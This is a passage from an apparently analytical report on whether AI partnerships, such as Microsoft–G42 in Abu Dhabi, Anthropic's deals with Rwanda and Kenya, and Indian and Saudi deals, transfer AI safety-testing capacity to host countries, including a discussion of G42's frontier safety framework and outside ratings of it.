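The careers of four famous authors and a handful of executives don't show what happened to the other 5,000 alumni, how many stayed in China, or how many would have had similar careers without Microsoft. Still, MacroPolo argues that China's AI industry would have developed significantly later without the lab, and the number of alumni in senior positions makes that plausible. The lab was also unusually well placed. It was next to Tsinghua University, one of China's best, and its researchers could leave for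 fast-growing local companies that wanted their skills.

But none of this shows that the lab passed on skill in AI safety. The documented successes are in vision, speech and language technology, and a researcher can become excellent at building face recognition without learning, or wanting, to ask who might suffer from it. These technologies were sometimes put to harmful uses. The US government placed Megvii on a trade blacklist for its part in surveillance in Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities have closely monitored the Uyghur population.

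Microsoft has been shrinking in China. *Microsoft retreats in China*, a Reuters report published by AsiaOne (2026), says that at least 15 of its branch offices and joint ventures there had shut in the previous five years. The company considered leaving the market in 2023 but stayed, partly to keep its access to Chinese engineers. Its Asian research arm now also has sites outside China, including one in Singapore that Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026) presents as a link between government, universities and industry. The people Microsoft trained in Beijing can keep using what they learned there, whatever the company does next.

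### Labs in Accra, Nairobi and Bengaluru

Foreign companies have also put AI researchers in Accra, Nairobi and Bengaluru. The Beijing history suggests judging such labs by what they pass on to others as well as by what they discover. Any university with the staff and computers can use a published method for testing a model in Twi or Kannada. If the lab keeps the test questions and results inside the company, a regulator in Ghana or India gains little from the work being done locally. The same applies to newer centres such as Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Abu Dhabi.

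Ownership of the results matters most for this unpublished material. Microsoft owned the Beijing lab, but Megvii and Facebook still used ResNet once it was public. A set of medical test cases, however, loses much of its value if developers can train their models on the answers. There may therefore be good reasons to keep it secret, in which case its owner decides who can run the test. A host government could ask for a copy to hold in confidence, so that its own staff could repeat the test after the company has left.

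Staff who leave a foreign lab can be as valuable to the host country as staff who stay, provided they can find work there. Press reports in 2024 said that Microsoft was closing its development centre in Lagos. Such a closure releases many trained engineers at once. Nigeria keeps much of the benefit if they join its banks, startups or public bodies, but loses most of it if the company moves the best of them to Nairobi or Seattle, or if they leave for other foreign employers. The number of jobs a lab creates is therefore a poor measure of its lasting effect without some idea of where its staff work five years later.

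A foreign lab can also weaken local organisations while it is open. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, warns that multinational technology companies draw talent away from domestic firms, which can slow the spread of knowledge. A regulator trying to hire one of the country's few experienced testers may have to compete with a foreign lab that pays several times as much.

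### Does safety skill travel less easily?

Skill in testing AI systems may not spread even where partnerships teach people to build and run them. Much of that skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and cannot fully write it down, and developers keep much of the rest confidential. Few customers pay for safety work, so local firms have little reason to learn it. If all of this is true, the usual ways of passing on skills will spread production skills more than safety skills.

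Testing depends partly on tacit skill. An experienced tester notices when a scoring rule has counted a polite evasion as a correct answer, or when a model has refused a dangerous request only because of its odd wording. A manual can mention such traps, but recognising a new one takes practice. Tacit skill is not unique to safety, since making a good engine requires it too. Chinese carmakers acquired that skill with very few patents changing hands, because their people worked in and around the joint ventures for years.

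The more important difference is that Chinese workers in a joint venture built the cars, while local staff in a typical AI partnership use or adapt a model that the developer tests at home. The local staff therefore never practise testing, the skill they would need to take to another employer. A partnership could change this by placing a ministry's staff in the developer's testing team for six months, or by having the developer's testers help the ministry with its own trial.

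Confidentiality is a stronger reason for doubt, at least for some kinds of safety work. UNCTAD reports that most new AI knowledge arises "behind closed doors", and that company researchers contributed only 3.8% of academic papers on AI in 2023. Both findings cover AI in general, and the share is low partly because academics write so many papers. But METR's experience with Anthropic's redactions shows that secrecy also affects safety evidence. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals as well as testers.

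However, much about evaluation is public. Researchers publish benchmarks, red-teaming methods and testing software, and AEF-1 sets out the conditions an evaluator should ask for. Confidentiality is therefore a much smaller obstacle to the ministry's triage test than to the kind of work METR does.

The lack of paying customers may be the hardest obstacle, because demand drove much of the learning in the factory studies. Javorcik notes that many multinationals required their suppliers to obtain international quality certificates, which gave those suppliers a reason to improve. Hardly anyone requires anything similar of the firms that install AI systems in ministries and hospitals. A programmer in Kigali who is good at finding a model's failures will probably earn more by building products with the model than by testing it.

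Defenders of the partnerships can answer that trained people carry their skills from job to job. The Beijing alumni are evidence of this for AI research in general, and Cohen and Levinthal's theory gives a reason to expect some of the same for safety. Someone who has spent two years adapting a model to national treatment guidelines already knows how to query it, how its answers vary and where its data come from. Teaching that person to run a proper test should take much less time than teaching someone who has only learned to write prompts.

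This makes deployment work useful preparation for safety work, but only if it includes real engineering and someone later offers a job in testing. Countries whose engineers build and repair AI systems gain more engineering experience than those that receive only licences and short courses, and could retrain some of these engineers as evaluators at fairly low cost. In the car industry, two firms that both wanted to sell cars needed years of contact for a modest gain. A six-month partnership that runs on free credits and employs nobody to test the result is much less likely to pass on skills.

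## How Microsoft's safety rules were passed to G42 in Abu Dhabi

Unlike a short partnership based on free credits, Microsoft's partnership with G42 had Microsoft's own money, the backing of two governments, and engineers at G42 who could already build language models. The partnership also addressed safety early. G42 adopted Microsoft's rules for responsible AI, published a frontier safety framework and built tests that others can use. There is much less evidence that the rules changed what G42 released, or that any public body in the UAE learned to test AI as a result.

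### The investment and the agreement with two governments

G42 began moving its older public cloud systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in November 2023. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. American officials had worried about G42's dealings with Chinese companies. They also had strong leverage, because G42 needed US government permission to obtain the most advanced American chips.

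Microsoft and G42 made commitments to the US and UAE governments in an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which both governments oversee. Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) describes some of what followed, though it doesn't set out the agreement's terms. G42 stopped doing business with anyone on the US Consolidated Screening List, which names people and organisations under American trade restrictions. A joint compliance committee meets every quarter, and teams from the two companies review progress every week.

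G42 was also adopting Microsoft's responsible-AI policies, which govern how staff design and use AI applications, require safety and cybersecurity plans for training and deploying models, and establish red teaming. Microsoft wrote that this was in connection with the partnership and "the commitments made to the U.S. and UAE governments". So the safety rules were at least partly a condition of the deal, which is unusual among the partnerships described so far.

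The trade rule is much easier to enforce than the safety rules. An official can compare G42's customers with the screening list, and G42 could lose its chips if it breaches the rule. To judge whether G42's red teaming was thorough, the official would need to know what the testers tried, how long they had and what they found. In its announcement, Microsoft mentions the compliance committee next to the trade rule but does not say whether the committee looks at test results.

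### G42's frontier safety framework

In May 2024, a month after the investment, G42 signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising with the other signatories to publish frontier safety frameworks. It published its own in February 2025 with help from two organizations that are not its commercial partners, METR and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management.

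The framework covers two dangerous abilities, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes in detail. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, or help design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage. G42 evaluates models throughout their life and tightens safeguards as the models' abilities grow.

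The safeguards come in two sets, one for deployment and one for security, each with four levels. According to G42's summary, the first deployment level requires only basic protection. The second adds real-time monitoring and filters on users' requests, and the third adds red teaming and a gradual release. The security levels protect the model's weights from theft. A model at the lowest level may be suitable for open release, while the top two levels should withstand state-backed thieves. In METR's excerpts, those two levels are worded so similarly that it is hard to tell what the fourth adds.

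The framework is fairly complete by industry standards. METR checked twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements, including conditions for halting a model's development and rules on how often to test it. Only six had all nine: G42, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

But G42 describes its thresholds in words, so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether a model has crossed one. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are well behind the most advanced, shows how to make a threshold measurable. The company chooses cheap public benchmarks and sets limits well below the scores of experts and leading models. On one multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57%, so a company might set its limit at 45%. These benchmarks are enough as long as the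 company's models stay under every limit and it has not trained them specially on chemical or biological data. Once a model reaches a limit, the company has to run more intensive evaluations and notify an outside auditor. A developer in any country can use this template without a partnership with Microsoft.

G42 has also described its framework as broader than it is. In a February 2025 press release, it said that its thresholds assess "autonomous decision-making risks", among other risks, and it repeated the claim in October. But the thresholds that METR quotes cover only biology and cyberattacks, and G42's own summary lists autonomous operation as a possible future addition.

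Microsoft's own framework covers risks that G42's does not, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced autonomy. If G42 had copied Microsoft's framework, it would probably have kept these categories. G42 appears to have drawn on Microsoft for its general policies on responsible AI, and on the Seoul commitments, METR and SaferAI for its rules on severe risks.

### An outside rating, by one of the framework's helpers

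Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve frameworks for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped under four equally weighted headings.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
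| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Median of twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

G42 ranked third, above Microsoft. However, SaferAI had helped write the G42 framework it was rating, and the criteria build on earlier work by one of the study's authors. Stelling and colleagues disclose this help and give reasons for every score, so readers can check the scores. Even so, SaferAI's advice probably gave G42 a better idea of what SaferAI would reward.

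G42's biggest advantage over Microsoft was in governance. Stelling and colleagues praised its dedicated risk committee, its clear procedures for raising concerns, and its plans for independent internal audits and annual external ones. They also found that G42 was vague about how much risk it would accept, promised little about sharing test results, and did not show that its testers would try as hard as a real attacker. The weak commitment to sharing matters most to a regulator in Abu Dhabi, who would learn little from even a thorough test if the results stayed inside the company.

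The scores also measure only what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues note that Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time, and that outsiders struggle to judge such changes when companies publish no record of them. Changes to G42's framework could be even harder to follow, since G42's download page gives no date or version number. METR's December 2025 comparison lists numbered versions for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none for G42.

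### What G42 had done by October 2025

G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) is the company's fullest account of its own safety work. It describes both finished work and intentions, often in the same paragraph, so it helps to separate them.

| Area | Done | Begun | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Basic course taken by 92% of full-time staff | A network of "ambassadors" for responsible AI in the business units | In-depth training for engineers, data scientists and product managers; advanced training for the ambassadors |
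| Testing | AraGen and MEDIC benchmarks; criteria for AI in energy systems | Red teaming by people and programs; more Arabic tests for health and energy | Wider coverage of languages and cultures |
| Oversight | Written terms for an executive council; an anonymous hotline | Procedures for reporting incidents | Interviews and workshops with people affected by the systems |
| Records and audits | A register of models; a checklist of more than 40 questions for suppliers | Risk information on model cards; automated governance tools | Annual external audits; alignment with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI |

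The 92% is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how many people can test a model. The course covers AI risks, ethical requirements and the EU's AI Act. The people most likely to run tests, such as engineers and data scientists, were still waiting for practical training in reducing bias and assessing a system's effects.

G42 describes a review committee that can ask for changes, demand more safeguards or stop a project. It calls the committee independent, although the committee is part of the company. The report does not name a project that the committee stopped or give any results from red teaming. G42 may well have examples and results that it prefers to keep confidential. Without them, outsiders can see that the company has procedures but cannot tell whether a bad result has ever delayed a product.

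The report is also inconsistent about how much of the work is finished. In one chapter, G42 explains how its practices already align with the risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. In a later chapter, it says it aims to incorporate guidance from the same framework. Both can be true if the work is partly done, but the only support for the finished part is G42's own account.

External audits would help with this, and they are the clearest example of G42 promising more than it has done. G42 promised annual external reviews in February 2025, but in October it still wrote that it "will conduct" them. By then, SaferAI had given G42 credit for the commitment in its rating. In 2026 G42 signed an agreement with Credo AI, an American company that sells AI governance software. Such software can help a company track its assessments, but an auditor still has to judge their quality.

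### AraGen, MEDIC and the annotators in Al Ain

The two benchmarks are better evidence of skill than the committees, because people outside G42 can see and use them. AraGen tests how well models write in Arabic, scoring them on six qualities: correctness, completeness, conciseness, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Only harmlessness is mainly about safety. If all six counted equally, a model could get no points for harmlessness and still score 83%, so a ministry that cared about harm would need to check the harmlessness score separately.

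MEDIC is closer to what a health ministry needs. M42, G42's health-care affiliate, built it to evaluate language models for clinical work, and its five headings include ethics and bias, as well as clinical safety. It can score a model's output without a reference answer, so testing open-ended tasks such as summarising a patient's notes takes less work. One method is to draw questions from the notes and check whether the summary gives the same answers. If the notes mention a penicillin allergy and the summary leaves it out, the summary fails the check.

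Neither benchmark would replace the triage test from the earlier example, which needs cases from the country's own clinics. But people who built MEDIC work in Abu Dhabi and would know how to help with such a test.

G42 has also trained beginners through QudraTech, a programme launched in May 2024. It teaches Emiratis in Abu Dhabi and Al Ain about red teaming, responsible AI and data annotation (labelling data for AI systems). By October 2025 it had 130 annotators at work, and 94% of its participants had no previous experience with AI. Participants also translated Microsoft's introductory course on AI for social causes.

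Most of the results G42 lists for QudraTech are data for building products. The annotators contributed over 100 hours of Arabic speech, digitised more than 70,000 pages and added 14 billion tokens (short pieces of text) to the training data of Jais, an Arabic language model. They also worked on evaluation datasets, but G42 reports no red-teaming findings from them. On the five levels, this work is mainly adaptation, with some content contributed to tests. Still, a UAE regulator looking to hire junior testers would find some people there who know the basics.

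### The Responsible AI Future Foundation

Microsoft and G42 announced in September 2024 that they would jointly found and fund a centre for responsible AI. They launched it in Paris in February 2025 as the Responsible AI Future Foundation, with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) as its research partner. G42 tasked it with research, including methods for AI safety and tools that explain a model's decisions, and with practical help on governance, such as ways to assess risk, technical audit tools and external ethics boards. Rose (2025) reported in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 and Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation* that its guidance would start with energy, finance and health, and that it would employ 15 research professors from MBZUAI.

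The foundation's first hire was Laura Haaber Ihle, an AI ethics and governance specialist with a fellowship in Harvard's philosophy department. Zawya's *AI access and governance take center stage* names Joanna Shields, a British peer and former technology executive, as the foundation's executive chair. In September 2026 the Emirates Foundation signed an agreement in New York with what appears to be the same foundation. Al Mahmoud (2026), in *Emirates Foundation links up with Responsible AI*, describes the deal as part of a UAE-led push for philanthropic AI. Such philanthropy may do a lot of good, but it is quite different from auditing models.

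These announcements describe the foundation's plans and name two of its leaders, but they do not show whether the 15 professors took up their posts or whether a regulator or hospital has used one of the promised audit tools. A published tool would be the better sign of capacity, because others could keep using it if Microsoft and G42 stopped paying.

G42 says the foundation is independent of its founders, to protect research quality and avoid conflicts of interest. At the launch, however, G42 named Inception, one of its own companies, as programme lead. The two founders also agreed to fund the foundation. This arrangement need not distort research on topics such as bias in Arabic medical texts. But it would be a serious problem if the foundation found a G42 model unsafe, because a G42 company would be helping to run the organisation that had to publish the result.

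Microsoft's other contribution in Abu Dhabi, a branch of its AI for Good Lab, focuses mainly on applications. It works with charities and public bodies on food security, climate resilience and language models for neglected languages. These projects could teach people a good deal about adapting AI, and they would need testing, but evaluation is not their stated purpose.

### The first K2 Think release

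In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, an open-weight reasoning model. The release was an early practical test of G42's policies, and outside testers got past the model's safeguards within hours.

The episode shows that the safeguards were weak at release. Any testing beforehand either missed the weakness or found it and did not stop the launch. Timing may partly explain this. G42's framework had a three-phase timetable. The first six months were for setting up committees and basic security, and the next six were for expanding red teaming and monitoring. K2 Think came out around the start of the second phase, counting from the framework's publication, so some of the promised testing may not yet have been in place.

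The episode does not show that the model was dangerous in the framework's sense, because a model can have weak safeguards without having the abilities that would cross either threshold. Nor does it show that G42 is unusually careless, since testers have also got past the safeguards of leading American models. Skilled users can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model, so it matters more whether someone had measured K2 Think's dangerous abilities before release. It is unclear whether G42's committees or the university had the final say.

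### Why G42 adopted the rules

The three plausible explanations are pressure from Washington, G42's commercial interest and the skill it already had. All three could be true, but they lead to different expectations for other countries.

Pressure from the US government best explains the timing. G42 adopted the trade rule and Microsoft's policies in the months after the investment, and Microsoft linked the policies to commitments to governments. But US officials worried mainly that technology might reach China, so they had a strong reason to check G42's customers and computer security, and less reason to ask whether its models gave safe medical advice in Arabic.

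Commercial interest could explain why G42 went further. The company trains its staff in the EU's AI Act, which is not law in the UAE, and classifies its systems by the Act's risk categories. This makes sense for a company that needs to persuade foreign customers to trust it. Microsoft had a similar interest, because the two companies sell AI on Azure to the same customers and a scandal at G42 would harm both.

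G42 could carry out Microsoft's safety policies more easily because it had existing expertise to draw on. It had helped build Jais in 2023, before Microsoft invested, and researchers at MBZUAI design their own Arabic safety tests.

Skill alone was not enough to produce a safety framework. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, builds the Falcon language models and signed the same commitments in Seoul, yet Stelling and colleagues list it among six signatories that had not published a framework. Microsoft's investment was not enough either, since the same list includes Mistral AI and Inflection AI, and Microsoft had invested in both. G42 stood out for the scrutiny it faced in Washington and for how much it stood to lose there. A handful of companies cannot settle the question, but the comparison suggests that G42 published a framework because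 it faced outside pressure and was already able to respond.

It is also unclear how much Microsoft taught G42 and how much it only set requirements. The two companies describe shared policies, committees and weekly reviews, but they do not describe Microsoft testers working inside G42's teams, which would be the closest equivalent to the close contact in China's car ventures. G42 could have gained some practical skill from the weekly reviews if they covered tests and failures. If they mainly covered trade rules and the move to Azure, G42 probably learned more about evaluation from METR, SaferAI and its own researchers.

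### Whether any of it reached a UAE regulator

In its transparency report, G42 recognises that the "UAE Ministry of AI" is responsible for overseeing AI, and it follows the government's ethics principles. The report does not describe the ministry testing a G42 model, receiving test results or questioning a release.

The UAE's minister of state for AI, the head of its telecoms and digital government regulator, and a G42 executive all attended a round table on AI regulation, according to the UAE government's *Towards a Responsible Future of AI* (2025). The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) reports that UAE officials also signed the San Francisco Declaration with officials from nine other countries. Such meetings and declarations can lead a government to set up a testing team, but they don't provide one by themselves.

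The partnership's closest link to the state is Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which endorsed the foundation. The council's job is to develop research and raise the emirate's standing in AI, so it is more a promoter than a regulator. Its first chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also chaired G42. An official who wanted to restrict one of the company's models would have to challenge some of the most powerful people in the country.

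On the five levels, G42 can operate and adapt AI systems and design and run its own tests. It has also given itself the power to stop a project based on the results, though it has published no example of doing so. The UAE as a country has gained less. It has more people with relevant skills, two public benchmarks and a foundation that may produce useful tools, but none of these gives a public body the right to direct G42's testers or see their results.

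The UAE is still better placed than most governments with an AI partnership. It jointly oversees the assurance agreement with Washington and can afford to hire people who worked on MEDIC. Within a year, a health regulator in Abu Dhabi could probably assemble a competent team to test a clinical chatbot, if the government wanted such a team and let it publish unwelcome results about G42.

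## What other partnership agreements promise and deliver

Ten other partnerships show how unusual G42's safety framework is. They involve three governments, large companies in India and Saudi Arabia, a Chinese cloud provider and a charitable foundation. Most put AI tools into wide use, and only one publicly lists safety evaluation among its subjects.

The same checklist can be applied to all ten. It includes access to models or credits, deployment by the partner, and training for the partner's users and developers, all of which build deployment capacity. It also includes safety evaluation, the right to publish the results, and a role for a regulator, which bear on safety capacity. The remaining items are data collection and test writing in local languages. Local-language data can serve either purpose, because a developer can use the same Kinyarwanda sentences to train a model or to test one.

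Companies and governments rarely publish the full text of these agreements. A promise missing from the announcements may still be in the contract, so it counts here as unpublished rather than absent.

### Rwanda and Anthropic

Anthropic's work with Rwanda began in November 2025 with Chidi, a learning companion that runs on Claude and asks students guiding questions instead of giving them answers. ALX, a company that trains young Africans for technology jobs, was already offering Chidi to its students, and Rwanda agreed to try it in public education. The Ministry of Education's *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative* gives the fullest terms. Anthropic pays for the use of its models, ALX provides training and delivery, and the government contributes policy guidance and access to schools but no money. Up to 2,000 educators and a group of civil servants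 take an ALX course on using AI at work. Those who finish get a year of access to Claude tools, which for government developers include Claude Code, a programming tool.

These terms made the pilot cheap for Rwanda but left it little bargaining power. A government that pays for a service can withhold payment until the service passes a test, but Rwanda could only refuse to take part or close its schools to the project.

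The education minister, Joseph Nsengimana, promised that the government would judge the pilot by results it could measure and expand whatever worked, while protecting privacy and academic honesty. If the ministry designs that assessment itself and is prepared to stop the project, it will be exercising something close to safety capacity. A working group of ALX, Anthropic and the government was also meant to record lessons for national policy on AI in education. Two of its three members supply the product, so the ministry would need its own evidence. It could compare students at colleges that use Chidi with students at similar colleges that don't, and ask lecturers to check a random sample of Chidi's answers for mistakes.

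The first figures were about use. Anthropic (2025) counted over 1,100 conversations and nearly 4,000 learning sessions in the two weeks after ALX introduced Chidi on 4 November, and reported that nine out of ten users had a positive experience. (The education ministry gives almost the same totals for the first two days.) ALX has more than 200,000 learners, so these numbers cover very few of them. They also don't measure whether Chidi's answers were correct, and a student who gets a confident wrong answer may still be satisfied with it.

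In February 2026 the partners signed a three-year memorandum of understanding that extended their work to health and to government software. Anthropic says it will support the health ministry's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its efforts to reduce malaria and maternal deaths. Developers across government get Claude, Claude Code, training and API credits. The memorandum also covers the earlier education deal, which Anthropic now says includes 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators. Anthropic called it its first multi-sector government memorandum in Africa.

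Anthropic and the government have not published the memorandum, and their summaries omit much that a safety assessor would want to know. "Support" for the malaria programme could mean a chatbot that advises patients, a tool that helps nurses, or software that manages the ministry's spreadsheets. The difference matters because bad advice to a feverish child's parents could be fatal, whereas a spreadsheet error may be only a nuisance. The summaries do not mention safety testing, a right to publish test results or a role for a regulator. They also do not cover what happens to the teachers' licences after the first year, although the memorandum lasts for three.

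### The argument over the Rwandan deal

Alayande complained that the partnership is about adoption and, more harshly, called it "a nice way to put market capture". He told Harris that training government programmers on Claude gives them some skills but also ties them to Anthropic's product. Mutale Nkonde, a visiting policy fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, doubted that Rwanda could defend its interests against a foreign company as well as a Western country could, but thought the deal could be very positive if it trained Rwanda's best technical talent to a high level. Chander, who welcomed the access to advanced models, wanted Rwanda to make sure Anthropic does not misuse its data.

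Anthropic did not respond to Harris before publication, but at the signing it had described a long-term collaboration that prioritises capacity building and "local autonomy over how new technologies are introduced". Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation answered the charge of dependence similarly, writing that building skills and institutions should let educators and public servants adopt AI sustainably and use it safely. The minister, Paula Ingabire, said the focus was on designing as well as deploying systems, with attention to local needs.

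Alayande is largely right about the content of the deal. Nearly everything specific in it concerns the use of Anthropic's products, and the replies describe good intentions without naming a mechanism, such as a test that Rwanda controls or a right to leave. But he goes too far if he means that the deal builds no capacity. Government programmers who build applications on Claude will learn to adapt a model, and much of that skill would carry over to a competitor's model. His preferred remedy, local computing and eventually Rwandan models and chips, would reduce dependence on foreign suppliers but would not by itself teach anyone to test a model for harm.

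Rwanda also has a shortage of specialists that money alone cannot quickly fix. In a newspaper column republished by allAfrica as *From Policy to People* (2026), Carl Mabuka describes looking for someone in Kigali who could fine-tune a language model (train it further) to sound natural in Kinyarwanda. Mabuka could think of only two people, both busy for the rest of the year. This is only one writer's account, but it suggests that an evaluation team would compete for the same few specialists as everyone else. Training developers is a sensible first step for such a country, though it falls well short of building safety capacity.

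The country has some of the legal and institutional basis for testing. Harris notes that its AI policy requires organisations that process personal or sensitive data to regularly verify that their safety and security measures work. By August 2026 the government had also approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency, according to allAfrica's *Early-Stage Startups Highlight Gaps New AI Agency Could Solve* (2026). The startups in that report want the agency to improve infrastructure and open opportunities for private companies. If the agency also gets a mandate and a budget for testing, it could become the kind of public partner that Australia already had when it signed with Anthropic.

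On 30 November 2026, ALX, Anthropic and the Rwandan government reported first-year results for the teaching programme (Whitehead, 2026, *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*). The results concern education and come from the organisations that run the programme, so they are a poor guide to whether Claude is safe to use in a clinic.

Rwanda is also the first country in Horizon1000, a $50 million health programme of the Gates Foundation and OpenAI, so its health ministry will be dealing with two rival developers at once. If the ministry's doctors wrote one set of test questions, they could put them to both companies' models and compare the errors. The ministry could also switch to the second supplier if the first one's model failed, although it would still need staff to run the comparison and an official willing to act on it.

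### Kenya and Chile

Kenya's declaration with Anthropic, signed seven months after the Rwandan memorandum, is vaguer about products but covers more of the checklist because it includes AI safety and evaluation. Capital FM Kenya reports that Kenyan law, including data protection and cybersecurity rules, will govern any use of data under future programmes. Kenya also keeps authority over its public data under the declaration.

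The data clause gives Kenyan authorities a clear legal basis for stopping misuse of patient records. It gives much less protection to patients who get bad advice from a chatbot. The chatbot can comply fully with data protection law and still tell a woman with a dangerous pregnancy complication to stay at home.

The Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary and the foreign ministry will guide the work, in coordination with other institutions. They can bring ministries together, but someone else will have to write test questions and run models. The declaration does not assign that job to anyone, and Diarra reports that Kenya's wider AI strategy has no funding. Kenya does have an AI safety institute that has taken part in international tests. A first programme under the declaration could make the commitment testable by giving that institute direct access to Anthropic's models and a small budget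 of its own.

Chile's agreement is part of OpenAI for Countries, which OpenAI launched in May 2025. The company offered to help governments build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services, and finance startups. It also promised to keep improving its safety controls, but it would do that work itself. The Chilean version is much smaller and leaves the details for later. If officials only learn to draft letters with ChatGPT, Chile will gain little ability to judge the tool. A workshop on measuring how often ChatGPT misreads a grant application would cost about the same and be more useful to a future tester.

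### Reliance, Tata and Infosys

The largest commitments come from companies. Reliance, Tata and Infosys are national champions only in a loose sense, since the Indian government controls none of them, but they have the engineers, customers and political standing that foreign developers look for in a partner.

Reliance announced partnerships with Meta and Google in August 2025. Reliance and Meta planned a joint venture to sell AI tools to Indian businesses, with an initial investment of ₹8.55 billion (about $100 million). Reliance would own 70% and Meta 30%, and the tools would use Meta's open-weight Llama models. Reliance and Google planned data-centre capacity in the western city of Jamnagar. In October they began giving customers of Jio, Reliance's mobile network, 18 months of free access to Google's premium AI plan, starting with people aged 18 to 25.

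Reliance could learn quite different things from the two deals. Engineers in the Meta venture have to adapt models for particular customers, and Reliance can keep working with the weights it has downloaded if the venture ends. The Jio offer mainly gives Google a very large number of new users. Reliance can include Gemini in a phone plan without understanding how it works, and it earns more if customers like the service, whether or not anyone has checked, for example, the medical advice Gemini gives in Marathi.

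OpenAI and Tata announced their partnership in February 2026. OpenAI became a customer of Tata Consultancy Services' (TCS) data-centre business, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity and an option to grow to a gigawatt. Tata planned to give its employees ChatGPT, starting with several hundred thousand at TCS, and to have TCS's programmers use OpenAI's coding tool. TCS staff could also earn OpenAI certificates in AI skills.

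In Javorcik's Lithuanian study, local firms gained when they sold to multinationals, and the data-centre contract makes TCS a supplier to OpenAI. OpenAI has good reason to teach TCS how to keep the servers cool, secure and running. But suppliers learn what their customers need from them, and OpenAI does not need TCS to test its models for dangerous behaviour.

Infosys has a stronger commercial reason to learn testing. It agreed with Anthropic, also in February 2026, to build systems on Claude for telecoms companies first and then for banks, manufacturers and software teams. Many of these customers work in regulated industries and may refuse to pay for a system that invents account balances, so they might demand proof that it is reliable. Most AI partnerships lack such customers. Infosys also had some expertise already, having released open-source tools a year before the deal for detecting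 problems such as biased answers and leaks of personal data.

Even so, a bank pays for tests of failures that would cost it money. It may have little interest in whether the same model helps fraudsters write convincing messages to people who are not its customers. The results also belong to Infosys and the bank, and no public body can direct the work, as with G42's safety team.

### Humain in Saudi Arabia

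Humain is a Saudi national champion owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The kingdom launched it in May 2025 to build data centres, models and applications. Among its American partners, Nvidia and AMD soon agreed to supply chips, Amazon's cloud division announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion and training for Saudi citizens, and Elon Musk's xAI later planned a large data centre and nationwide use of its Grok models. Humain also offers an Arabic chatbot based on a Saudi model.

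As in the UAE, the strictest public conditions came from the US government. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain to buy advanced Nvidia chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest processors, on the condition that it meet security and reporting requirements. Like the trade rule that applies to G42, these conditions do not address whether Grok or Humain's own chatbot gives safe answers in Arabic.

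Humain runs data centres and has its own model, so it controls resources that a tester in Kigali would have to borrow. Saudi Arabia could not easily blame a lack of money or computing power if it did no independent evaluation. But because the state owns Humain, officials who asked for a test would risk embarrassing the government's own project.

### Huawei and Alibaba

Chinese companies offer a similar mix of infrastructure, models and training. CSIS argues that governments in poorer countries are choosing between Western systems that can be hard to deploy and Chinese alternatives that may cost less but bring dependence and a risk of surveillance. It says China's Digital Silk Road, a programme for exporting digital technology, creates such dependence around the world. Most of this worry also applies to the American deals, because a ministry that builds its services on one company's cloud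 will find it hard to leave, wherever the company is based.

An announcement can be poor evidence that a partnership exists, as a Huawei project in Malaysia shows. In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI servers by 2026 as part of a national project that would also use models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A week earlier, the US government had warned that using Huawei's AI chips could break American export rules. Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei within a day or so, and the Malaysian government distanced itself from the project.

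Alibaba's cloud division opened an AI centre in Singapore in July 2025 to serve businesses well beyond the city. The company aimed to support 5,000 businesses and 100,000 developers with models and computing power, and to work with more than 120 universities and other institutions to train 100,000 AI professionals a year. The training target counts people who attend a course, so a developer who spends an afternoon learning to connect an online shop to an Alibaba model would presumably count as much as one who learns to find out when the model fails.

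Alibaba has released many of its models with open weights, which give Southeast Asian testers technical freedom that an API does not. Testers have this freedom whether or not they join Alibaba's programme, because the weights are published.

### The Gates Foundation and Anthropic

The partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation differs from the others because one of its funders does not sell AI. The $200 million programme combines Anthropic's credits with the foundation's grants, so a ministry or charity that receives both could, in principle, use the credits to run a model and the grant to pay people to check its answers.

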